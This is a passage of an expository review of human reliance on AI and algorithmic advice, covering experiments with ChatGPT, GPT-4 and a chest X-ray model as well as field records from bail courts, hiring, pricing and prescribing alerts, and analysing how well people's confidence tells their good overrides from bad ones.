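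Without feedback, participants put the most trust in the adviser who agreed with their confident answers, as the heuristic predicts. This adviser influenced them more than the one whose agreement didn't depend on their confidence. But its lead over the adviser who agreed when they were unsure was not statistically reliable, although the heuristic predicts that adviser would come last. The experiment therefore only partly supports the heuristic. With feedback, participants instead rated the adviser who agreed when they were unsure above the one who agreed when they were sure. Agreement is more useful when a person is unsure, because they would have kept a confident answer anyway.

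## Experiments in which people work with AI aids

Researchers scripted the advisers in the dot and colour experiments, so they could set the advisers' accuracy and confidence exactly. At work, advice comes as paragraphs or probabilities, people rarely know how often it is right, and they may learn the correct answer late or never. A threshold sweep requires people's own answers and confidence from before they see the advice, but few studies of realistic tasks record these.

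Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked people to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. Fernandes and colleagues gave people law school admission problems to solve with ChatGPT. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had people plan events using a text written by GPT-4. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested radiologists with an aid that reads chest X-rays.

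| Study | Participants | Aid and its accuracy | When people gave their confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson and colleagues | 295 people online | Invented predictions, right on 50% of faces | With the prediction in view |
| Fernandes and colleagues | 246 people online, then 452 | GPT-4o (May 2024 version), right on 68% of problems | After using the aid |
| Colombatto and colleagues | 200 people online, then 300 | A fixed GPT-4 text (early 2024) with key steps removed | Before and after writing each plan |
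| Agarwal and colleagues | 180 radiologists | CheXpert (2019), more accurate than about two thirds of them | In separate readings without the aid |

### Faces, with guidance that is right half the time

Pearson and colleagues showed participants 80 faces, half of them real, with a prediction beside each one. The researchers had invented the predictions, making 40 right and 40 wrong, but told one group that they came from people and the other that they came from an AI. Participants received a flat fee, and they got no feedback after three practice faces.

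The source of the guidance made no reliable difference. On average, people followed 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones, so they made 9.7 harmful overrides and 22.7 helpful ones, and scored 66%. They would have scored 50% by always following the aid, so overriding it often was sensible.

People would have done about as well without any guidance. The researchers' baseline, from an earlier study without guidance, is 67% accuracy, or 26.8 faces right in each half of the set. Right predictions raised this to 30.3, a gain of 3.5 faces, and wrong ones lowered it to 22.7, a loss of 4.1. The guidance may have done more harm than this, because the researchers' list of the chosen faces gives a mean accuracy of 71% in the earlier study.

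Pearson and colleagues also report a d′ of 0.90 and a negative response bias, c, of −0.28, which they interpret as a tendency to answer "real". Their definitions suggest that c instead shows a general tendency to follow the guidance. They count a hit when someone classifies a face correctly alongside right guidance, and a false alarm when someone classifies it wrongly alongside wrong guidance. In both cases the person has followed the guidance, so d′ here measures how much more often people followed right guidance than wrong guidance. The average counts fit this reading. People followed right guidance 30.3 times out of 40 and wrong guidance 17.3 times out of 40, which gives a d′ of 0.87 and a c of −0.26.

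Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Meta-d′, which measures how informative those ratings were, averaged 0.09 in the group with "human" guidance and 0.13 in the group with "AI" guidance. If these figures are comparable with the same groups' d′ values of 0.94 and 0.87, people's confidence ratings reflected 10 to 15% of the information available to them. A perfect judge of their own answers would have a type 2 AUC of about 0.65 at a d′ of 0.9, but only about 0.52 at a d′ of 0.1.

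The researchers conclude that participants could reflect on their judgements effectively, because accuracy rose with confidence in both groups. But when everyone's answers are pooled, accuracy can rise with confidence simply because the better performers are more confident, even if nobody can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. Meta-d′ comes closer to measuring that ability, which is what matters for overriding, and it was barely above zero.

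Even so, a low meta-d′ doesn't show that people were bad at telling their right answers from their wrong ones before they saw the guidance. They rated their confidence with the guidance in front of them, and they were right 64% of the time when they followed it and 70% when they overrode it. Anyone who felt surer because the guidance agreed with them would therefore have been surest on the less accurate group of answers. The study also can't show whether people were overconfident, because a confidence rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

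We therefore can't tell from this experiment which fault caused the 9.7 harmful overrides. With such a weak aid, people lost more by accepting wrong predictions than by overriding correct ones. Pearson and colleagues mention a face-matching study in which a simulated recognition system was more accurate than the people using it. Those people did worse than the system alone because they overturned its correct matches and let its mistakes stand.

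### Reasoning with ChatGPT

Fernandes and colleagues collected confidence ratings too late to explain anyone's overrides, but their second experiment included 207 people who worked alone. This group shows what kind of confidence people have on a task the aid does better than they do.

| Group | Score out of 20 | Own estimate of score | Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT, first experiment | 13.0 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
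| With ChatGPT, second experiment | 13.3 | 17.1 | 0.62 |
| Alone, second experiment | 9.7 | 13.6 | 0.61 |

The second experiment recruited both ChatGPT users and people working alone. The ChatGPT users scored 3.6 questions higher and estimated their scores 3.5 questions higher. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four questions, with no clear difference between them, so the aid doesn't seem to have caused the overconfidence. The first experiment had suggested that it might have, because the researchers' statistical model put the bias of ChatGPT users at about twice that of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI in earlier research. The second experiment also offered people 50 pence for an accurate estimate, but their estimates were no better than in the first.

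Confidence discrimination was weak in all three groups. In the group that worked alone, people rated their confidence at 78 out of 100 on average when they were right and 73 when they were wrong. The averages are reasonably reliable, but little can be concluded about individuals because each person answered only 20 questions. With about 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones, luck alone shifts a person's AUC by about 0.13 in either direction. In the first experiment, 36 of 246 people had an AUC no better than chance, but roughly that many would have even if everyone's true AUC were 0.62.

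The threshold model gives a rough estimate of how much these people could gain by overriding. People working alone got 49% of the problems right, and ChatGPT alone averaged 68% over 100 runs. If their errors are independent, the person is right in about 30% of the cases where exactly one of them is right, which is almost the same p as in the running example. An AUC of 0.61 corresponds to a d of about 0.4. With that d, even the best threshold would yield less than half a correct answer more per 100 disagreements than always deferring. Overconfidence makes the results worse, because these people's average confidence rating was about 75, higher than ChatGPT's 68% accuracy. Someone who took such ratings at face value would overrule ChatGPT most of the time.

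People seem to have been both overconfident and poor at confidence discrimination on this task, and curing the overconfidence would at best have brought them up to ChatGPT's level. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the ratings follow bell curves and takes the AUC over all answers instead of only the disagreements. It also ignores that people can read ChatGPT's argument and look for a flaw, which they couldn't do with the scripted advisers. Someone good at that could beat the threshold.

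ChatGPT users did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, by 0.7 questions in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. In the first experiment, 55% of users scored above ChatGPT's average of 13.65, but 59 of those 136 people beat it only narrowly, with a score of 14. The other 110 users averaged 10.8, which pulled the overall average below ChatGPT's. Some of them may have overruled right answers, and others may have received wrong ones, since ChatGPT's replies vary from one chat to the next. Harmful overrides were probably not very common, because 59% of users described copying the problems into ChatGPT and accepting the replies without checking them.

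People who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more in both experiments. In the second, their confidence also discriminated slightly less well between right and wrong answers. These correlations were only about 0.2 in magnitude, but they do not support the idea that people who know more about AI judge their work with it better.

Much stronger models have replaced the GPT-4o of May 2024, which makes overriding harder to justify. If ChatGPT were right on 90% of these problems and the person were still right on 49%, the person would be right in fewer than 10% of their disagreements.

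### Planning events with an AI text

Colombatto and colleagues had participants plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before planning each one, which is a more useful time to measure confidence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in their own planning and in the AI's information. They then wrote a list of steps, and in the first experiment they could press a button to see GPT-4's suggestions. Everyone who pressed it saw the same text, so skill at writing prompts did not affect the advice.

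People asked for the text on 81% of events. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about five, and the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about five. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that self-confidence affects reliance more than confidence in the AI does, but here the two effects were about equal in size. Confidence mattered much less once people had asked for the text. More than half of their plans were over 80% similar to GPT-4's on a measure of textual similarity, and an increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence lowered the similarity by only 3 points.

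People who declined the text wrote less complete plans, at least by the researchers' measure, which used GPT-4 to count how many steps of a model answer each plan contained. Their plans contained 27% of the steps, compared with 55% for people who had asked for the text. But confident people who decline help may differ from others in many ways, so in the second experiment the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive the text on two of their events or to work alone. Plans written alone contained 44% of the steps, and plans written with the text contained 56%.

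The text produced a gain of 12 points, less than half the gap in the first experiment. People randomly assigned to work alone also wrote much fuller plans than people who had chosen to. The comparison is loose because the experiments differ in other ways, such as how much the researchers cut from GPT-4's text. Still, the results fit the idea that many of the people who turned down the aid were not the ones who could best do without it.

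The researchers had also removed an important step from each GPT-4 text to see whether people would notice. In the first experiment, 30% of the plans by people who declined the text included the missing step, compared with 15% of the plans by people who asked for it. When people were randomly assigned to work alone or with the text, and three steps were missing per event, those working alone included 25% of the missing steps and those with the text 18%. The text made plans fuller but also led people to omit the steps missing from it. To avoid this error, which is the opposite of a harmful override, a person would need to notice a gap in the aid's answer.

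The two experiments gave different results on whether people's confidence in themselves matched their performance. Among people who asked for the AI text in the first experiment, those with more confidence in themselves wrote slightly less complete plans. Colombatto and colleagues concluded that the text had disrupted people's insight into their own performance. But confident people also copied slightly less of the text, which was fuller than their own plans, and this could also explain the result. In the second experiment, more confident people wrote slightly fuller plans, by about 3 points for each standard deviation of confidence, and were more likely to supply the missing steps. Neither link depended reliably on whether they had received the text. The second experiment is better evidence because it used random assignment, and it suggests that people's confidence before the task weakly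 predicted how well they would do.

Colombatto and colleagues also claim that receiving the text "causally boosts" people's confidence in themselves. There is good evidence that the text raised confidence in the AI, since people who received it ended up about a quarter of a standard deviation more confident in the AI than people who didn't. The average difference in self-confidence between the groups was zero. Among people with the text, self-confidence afterwards depended a little less on self-confidence beforehand. That could mean that the least confident people gained and the most confident lost, but it doesn't show a general boost. On a later event that everyone planned alone, people who had received the text were no more confident in themselves than the others.

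This work provides weak evidence of some confidence discrimination. It does not measure overconfidence, because a plan has no right answer to compare with a confidence rating of 6 out of 7. It does confirm that people with high self-confidence reject an aid before seeing its advice, and a count of overrides would miss these cases.

### Radiologists and an aid that beats most of them

CheXpert is an image-recognition model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the X-ray to estimate the probability that a patient has each of 14 conditions or abnormalities. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists X-rays from 324 past cases in Stanford's hospital system, some alone, some with CheXpert's probabilities, some with the patient's history, and some with both. For each condition, the radiologist used a slider to give a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

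Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers had five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital read every case. They counted a condition as present if the radiologists' average probability for it was above 50%. The main results cover two broad kinds of abnormality, those in the lungs and those in the heart and the area around it.

Most of the radiologists would have done better by copying CheXpert's probabilities than by relying on their own, but seeing those probabilities did not help them on average. With the X-ray alone, their stated probability was off by 0.227. Seeing the patient's history reduced this error by 0.011, or about 5%. Seeing CheXpert's probabilities increased it by 0.002, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. It also made the radiologists about 4% slower. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

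The radiologists' probabilities moved 18% closer to CheXpert's, so they had not ignored the aid. Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. CheXpert helped when its probability was near 0% or 100%, and did harm when that probability was in the middle. It also helped when the radiologist had been unsure about the case, and did harm when the radiologist had been almost certain that the condition was absent.

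The experiment is better for studying overrides than the other three because 68 of the radiologists read the same cases with and without the aid. Some left at least two weeks between readings of the same case, and the others read 50 cases alone before reading them again with CheXpert. The researchers therefore know how each one judged a case without the aid's influence. CheXpert gives probabilities, not recommendations, so an override is a matter of degree and means that the radiologist adjusts their judgement too little towards a probability that is in the right direction.

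Agarwal and colleagues measured this with a formula based on Bayes' rule. On the log-odds scale, a person who combines two independent pieces of evidence correctly adds them together. The researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each:

log-odds with the aid = 0.40 + 0.29 × (aid's evidence) + 1.10 × (own log-odds without the aid)

The aid's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely CheXpert's prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. A perfect Bayesian would have both weights equal to 1 and no constant.

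Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a condition is present, and CheXpert's prediction is nine times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the two judgements are independent, the correct probability is 69%, but the formula gives 38%. A radiologist who recommends follow-up only above 50% would therefore not recommend it, and if the condition is present, this is a harmful override.

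### Three explanations for the radiologists' result

One explanation, for which there is strong evidence, is that radiologists give too much weight to their own view compared with the aid's. The researchers fitted six versions of their model, with different assumptions about what radiologists take into account. In every version, the weight on the aid's evidence was between 0.19 and 0.35, and the weight on the radiologists' own view was between 1.05 and 1.10. So radiologists trust their own reading about as much as they would without the aid, and give the aid's evidence about a third or less of the weight it should have. The participants in the dot experiments erred in the same direction.

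This pattern seems to come more from how radiologists combine their own judgement with the AI's than from how confident they are. Overconfidence could in principle produce it, because a radiologist whose probabilities are too extreme would need more evidence to change their mind. But the aid still helped and harmed in the same situations after the researchers corrected each radiologist's probabilities to match the truth.

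Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, though. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who only underweights the aid always does at least as well with it as without it. Such a person moves towards the right probability without overshooting, so whenever the aid changes their decision, the new decision is better. Since CheXpert made some judgements worse, the radiologists must have been making another mistake.

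According to the researchers, radiologists treat the aid's evidence as independent of their own. But both work from the same image and tend to make the same mistakes. If a shadow looks like pneumonia to the radiologist, CheXpert will often identify it as pneumonia too, so their agreement shouldn't make the radiologist much more confident.

The same mistake affects disagreements, which matter more for overrides. Suppose a radiologist's impressions and an aid's scores both follow bell curves, with a d′ of 0.9 for the radiologist and 1.5 for the aid. If half of the patients have the condition and both kinds of error are equally serious, the radiologist alone is right 67.4% of the time and the aid alone 77.3%. If the errors in the impressions and scores have a correlation of ρ, the best weight on the radiologist's impression is proportional to 0.9 − 1.5ρ. At a correlation of 0.6 this weight is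 zero, so the radiologist's reading adds nothing to the aid's and the best policy is always to defer to the aid.

The table shows what happens if the radiologist doesn't know this. The second row uses the estimated weights of 0.29 and 1.10 without the constant. The third row treats the aid's evidence as independent and gives both sides full weight.

| How the radiologist decides | Right if errors are unrelated | Right if errors correlate at 0.6 |
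|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| Uses the estimated weights | 76.2% | 72.4% |
| Gives both sides full weight | 80.9% | 76.0% |
| Always defers | 77.3% | 77.3% |

If the errors are unrelated, a radiologist who gives full weight to both their own view and the aid's beats the aid by 3.6 points, but one who gives their own view too much weight does worse than the aid. If the errors are correlated, persuading the radiologist to give the aid full weight recovers 3.6 points but still doesn't match always deferring, because the radiologist treats shared evidence as separate. This example is invented, so it can't show how large each effect was among the real radiologists, but it shows that the two mistakes call for different corrections.

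The evidence that radiologists assume independence is less firm than the evidence that they underweight the aid. The researchers chose between versions of their model using a score that favors versions compatible with many testable conditions. The version with independence scored best, at −23.96, but a version that allows some dependence was close, at −21.12 (lower is better). The version with independence also only just passed the usual test of fit. Its statistic was 18.23, and 18.31 would have meant rejection at the 5% level.

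The data are weak evidence against the remaining explanation, poor confidence discrimination. If radiologists' confidence were unrelated to whether they were right, CheXpert should have helped them about as much when they were sure as when they were unsure. Instead it helped when they were unsure and did harm when they were almost sure that a condition was absent, so their confidence did distinguish some cases where they needed no help. The evidence is weak because most of the X-rays show no sign of any given condition, and even a reader with little insight would usually be right to call it absent.

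Confidence that discriminates well overall may still not help when the person and the aid disagree, as with the easy and hard cases. In the correlated column of the table above, the radiologist's confidence is as informative as their skill allows, with a type 2 AUC of about 0.65, but it can't be used to do better than the aid alone. A researcher who measured only the radiologist's discrimination would find no problem. The harmful overrides would come from evidence that the radiologist and the aid share.

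A threshold sweep could test this on the experiment's records, which contain each radiologist's own probability, the aid's probability and the agreed truth for the same cases. Agarwal and colleagues instead looked for the best rule for assigning cases based on the aid's prediction. For each range of predictions, they compared leaving the case to the aid, to a radiologist alone, and to a radiologist with the aid. They conclude that, unless radiologists' mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to the aid alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the aid.

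The experiment is now several years old. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) repeat its main findings in the abstract of a draft dated August 2026. The aid produced no average gain, and the radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. CheXpert dates from 2019 and can't read a patient's notes, the only source that reliably improved the radiologists' judgement. An aid that could also read the notes would have some of the information that the radiologists had and CheXpert lacked, so the radiologists would be right in fewer of their disagreements with it.

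## Records of overrides in courts, shops and hospitals

In a laboratory, participants can answer before they see any advice, and the experimenter knows the right answer. Workplace records seldom include either answer. A court file contains an algorithm's recommendation, the judge's decision and sometimes what the defendant did next, but not how confident the judge was. When the judge follows the recommendation, the file doesn't show whether the judge already agreed with it or deferred to it.

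Files also leave out the outcome of the choice that nobody made. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, we never learn whether that person would have come back to court. The gap takes a different form in each setting:

| Setting | Recommendation | Outcome on record | Outcome missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions | Release or detain | New arrests and missed court dates of released defendants | What detained defendants would have done |
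| Hiring | A green, yellow or red test score | How long hired workers stayed | How long rejected applicants would have stayed |
| Chest X-rays read without an aid | None | Pneumonia diagnosed later in patients sent home without a diagnosis | Whether patients treated for pneumonia really had it |
| Drug alerts | Change the prescription | Reviewers' verdicts on a sample of overrides | Verdicts on the alerts that doctors obeyed |

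These records have no confidence ratings, so researchers can't run a threshold sweep on them. A rougher method is to compare people who override at different rates.

### What override rates can reveal

An override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were right. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests in Knowable Magazine that hospitals monitor how often radiologists agree with their AI aids, and talk to anyone who accepts 99 results out of 100 from an aid that is right 95% of the time. This would catch people who have stopped checking, but a radiologist who accepts exactly 95% may be no better at spotting the aid's errors. If they choose their overrides at random on a two-choice task, they will override the aid 20 times in 400 scans and be right about once.

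The success rate of the overrides is more useful, for the same reason as in experiments that pay or instruct people to override less. Suppose several people are equally good at a task and see similar cases. If the people who override less often have a higher success rate when they do, the frequent overriders probably set their thresholds for overriding too low. If the success rate is about the same however often people override, poor discrimination is the likelier fault.

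When the aid recommends a number, such as a price or an order quantity, the size of the override can serve as a proxy for confidence. A manager who changes an order from 100 units to 300 is presumably more confident than one who changes it to 110. If confidence discriminates between good and bad overrides, large changes should succeed more often than small ones.

An experiment can compare the same person before and after they cut down on overrides. In the field, people choose their own rates, and those who override rarely may differ in other ways too. Differences in skill can produce either pattern:

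| Person | d | Disagreements they win | Overrides per 100 disagreements | Overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 0 | 45% | 20 | 45% |
| Trainee | 0 | 25% | 60 | 25% |
| Veteran | 1.5 | 50% | 60 | 72% |
| Trainee | 1.5 | 30% | 24 | 72% |

In the top pair, neither person's confidence helps predict whether an override will be right, and the trainee's overrides would be right 25% of the time at any threshold. The trainee's threshold nevertheless looks too low, because the person who overrides less succeeds more. In the bottom pair, both people discriminate well, but their discrimination looks poor because their success rates are the same. The veteran can use a lower threshold because they are right more often when they disagree with the AI.

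Differences in cases cause the same problem. Suppose a shop's stocking system forecasts demand from past sales. It has little data on new products, so a buyer who handles new lines may override it often and successfully, while a colleague with established lines overrides it rarely and usually fails. Comparing the two buyers reveals hardly anything about their judgment, because their products differ. Assigning cases at random largely removes the problem. Some courts and emergency departments come close to this, because whoever is on duty takes the cases that come in.

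### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges' decisions to release or detain defendants before trial. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm is a simple points system based on factors such as age and prior convictions. It scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommends detention only for the highest arrest score, which about 16% of defendants receive. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

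Overrides are unusually easy to assess in this city because judges are legally supposed to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The researchers calculated what share of released defendants would have committed misconduct if the algorithm had released as many people as the judge did, starting with the lowest risk scores. Because the number released is the same, a judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently, not by wanting to release more or fewer people.

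For this comparison, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Judges work in shifts, so each one sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the people they release are close to the whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, fitted a line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. This gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants, and 13.8% for the roughly four fifths whom the algorithm would release. They repeated this at other score cutoffs and joined up the results.

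The estimated share of judges who do worse than the algorithm depends heavily on this extrapolation, which puts it at 90%. If the only assumption is that somewhere between none and all of the jailed defendants would have offended, the share could be anything from 0% to 98%. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the rest, it was still at least 87%.

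On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. When the algorithm releases four fifths of defendants, it beats random release by only about one point, so a judge who does slightly more than a point worse than the algorithm does worse than random.

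Still, overconfidence alone can't explain a result worse than random release. If a judge overrides too readily, can't tell which recommendations are wrong, and keeps the same release rate, the misconduct rate will be somewhere between the algorithm's and that of random release, however many overrides the judge makes. To do worse than random, a judge has to release riskier defendants and jail safer ones. Overconfidence would only make such a judge act on bad judgement more often.

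Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they did, and the better and weaker judges overrode it at similar points on the risk scale. This is evidence that the judges differed mainly in which recommendations they rejected, and that a higher threshold for overriding would not, on its own, have made the weaker judges as good as the stronger ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because estimates for individual judges are noisy and a study of 62 judges could miss a modest relationship. The weaker judges would still have gained from overriding less, since following the algorithm would have produced better results than their own decisions did.

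### What marks the judges who gained

About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because judges' performance persisted from the earlier half of their cases to the later half. Judges who looked one point worse than the algorithm in the earlier half were on average 0.69 points worse in the later half.

To see what the better judges had in common, the researchers formed a "high-skill" group of every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This loose standard admits some judges who probably do worse than the algorithm when they override it. Even so, the group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it. Experience, sex, race, political party and legal training didn't distinguish the two groups, but former police officers were 25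 points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The two groups used the algorithm's inputs almost identically. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's releases from those inputs, and the predicted decisions of both groups were slightly worse than the algorithm's. The better judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the other judges' were worse. The difference therefore seems to come from information that the algorithm doesn't use, which helped one group and misled the other.

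Some of that information appears in the report that judges read before the hearing. The weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicts misconduct well, and more likely to release people with aggravating factors, which do predict it. They also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often, without a report on what the defendant could pay, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to race, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money.

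The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges' release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better group's rose by 0.2. Both estimates have a standard error of 2.2 points, so the gap between the groups is only suggestive. It does fit the rest of the evidence, because if judges become surer that people are dangerous after hearing about someone else's crime, their confidence is changing for reasons unrelated to the case.

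The court records can't show whether the better judges felt surer when they were right. These judges were good at choosing when to override the advice, but that may come from well-placed confidence or from a habit, such as always asking about drug treatment.

### When fear of blame sets the override rate

An override rate can also change without any change in confidence. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences judges expect from a decision. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release goes wrong. Judges may therefore follow advice they doubt or reject advice they believe.

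Elections also change what judges risk by overriding, which makes them close to a field test of overriding less. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after. Misconduct rates changed little. If the judges had given up their worst overrides first, misconduct should have fallen, so the result favours poor discrimination as the explanation, but only slightly, because such recommendations are a small part of the caseload. Where they make up 16% of cases, as in the city above, a 10-point change in how judges treat them affects fewer than 2 defendants in 100.

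### Hiring managers and merchants

Hiring records can be studied much like bail records, with job tenure as the outcome instead of misconduct. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test gave each applicant a green, yellow or red score, and managers could hire whom they liked. The median worker left after 99 days, so tenure was a sensible measure of a good hire. Introducing the test increased tenure by about 25%.

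Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired an applicant while one with a better rating (green is best, then yellow, then red) went unhired. The exception rate, the count divided by the maximum possible for that applicant pool, averaged 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time, even compared with colleagues at the same location. The researchers conclude that managers often make exceptions out of bias or error, and they mention overconfidence about reading candidates as one such error.

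The researchers compared the average quality of all of each manager's hires, not the success rate of the exceptions, so this result differs from the pattern that low thresholds should produce, although it looks similar. The link between exceptions and tenure shows that most of the managers should have made fewer exceptions, but not which failure they had, because average results get worse with more overrides under either one.

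A second comparison measures the success of individual exceptions more directly. Some green applicants whom a manager passed over were hired from the same pool a month or more later. They stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference too noisy to rely on. Passed-over greens and yellows stayed 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than reds hired ahead of them. If the managers had useful private information, their exceptions should have stayed longer than the people they displaced, and they didn't. But the comparison includes only passed-over applicants who were eventually hired, and they may have been better than those who never were. It also pools managers, so it doesn't show whether those who made few exceptions chose them better.

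Another weakness is that the firms recorded hires but not job offers. If a green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception even though the manager did not choose to make one. The researchers found the same result when they kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often. They also checked whether managers were choosing faster workers who would leave sooner. Among the roughly one quarter of hires with data on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers.

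Firms can avoid some of these problems by experimenting, for example by letting managers override the system on randomly chosen products and comparing the results with the rest. The untouched products supply the missing outcome, which is what the system would have earned. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) studies merchants at a car-parts retailer who could override a data-driven tool, and Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments on managers who can overrule the pricing algorithms at Zalando, a large European online retailer. Comparing products with and without overrides measures only the net effect of overriding. To learn which failure caused a loss, a firm would also have to vary how many overrides managers may make, or compare large changes with small ones.

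### Separating skill from threshold in chest X-rays

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) has the field method that comes closest to separating threshold from discrimination, though the radiologists it studied had no AI aid. They were looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The data covered 5.5 million X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, where images are assigned to radiologists almost at random. Patients whom a radiologist wrongly clears tend to come back, so Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient returned with a pneumonia diagnosis within 10 days. They couldn't count false alarms, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia.

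Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed it more often would miss it less often. Diagnosis rates ranged from 8.9% at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 12.3% at the 90th, and miss rates from 0.2% to 1.8%. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, miss rates at the 10th and 90th percentiles differed by 0.7 percentage points.

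When two people see similar cases, the one who diagnoses more and also misses more is less skilled, because extra diagnoses made with equal skill can only catch more cases. Someone who diagnoses less is also less skilled if the increase in misses is larger than the drop in diagnoses. For example, making 10 fewer diagnoses can add at most 10 misses, so if a person makes 10 fewer and misses 15 more, a higher threshold for diagnosing can't explain all the extra misses.

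Chan and colleagues then fitted a model with a separate skill and threshold for each radiologist. Skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in misses. The model also implies that radiologists treat a miss as about 6.7 times as bad as a needless diagnosis. Less skilled radiologists therefore have good reason to diagnose more patients to avoid misses, and making everyone diagnose at the same rate could do harm. Similarly, people who often override an AI aid may have a low threshold for doing so because they discriminate poorly, so the two faults needn't occur independently.

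The method also works for overrides on two-choice tasks, where an override is right exactly when the aid is wrong. The aid's error corresponds to the pneumonia, the override to the diagnosis, and an accepted error to a miss. Suppose three readers each see a similar set of 1,000 cases, and the aid is wrong on 100 cases in each set.

| Reader | Overrides | Aid's errors accepted | Helpful overrides | Harmful overrides |
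|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 200 | 30 | 70 | 130 |
| E | 150 | 70 | 30 | 120 |

Readers D and E both override more often than C. D accepts fewer wrong recommendations than C, which a lower threshold for overriding would explain by itself. E accepts more, so E must be worse at telling which recommendations are wrong. If each reader's doubts about the aid follow bell curves, the curves for wrong and right recommendations are about 1.6 standard deviations apart for C and D, and about 0.6 for E. C gets as many answers right as always deferring would. Both C and D could gain about 15 right answers by overriding only about 40 times, while E would do best to always defer.

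This measure suits field records because it doesn't require anyone to report their confidence. However, it combines people's skill at the task with their insight into that skill, so it can't show whether Reader E sees little in the images or sees plenty but trusts the wrong impressions.

### Drug alerts, and why many overrides are right

Prescribing software warns doctors about possible mistakes, such as two drugs that interact badly. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, note that numerous studies report frequent overrides of these alerts. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. Logs can undercount overrides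 when doctors drop an order after an alert and then prescribe the same thing again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes many doctors who did this, and so counts an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

Unlike court files, alert logs record what the doctor decided before seeing the advice, because an alert appears only after the doctor has chosen a drug. Researchers don't need to guess what the doctor would have done alone, and they can have someone read the patient's notes to judge whether the override was reasonable.

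*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides at random from each. Although these prescribers were the most likely to have a low threshold for overriding, the reviewers judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The inappropriate ones exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

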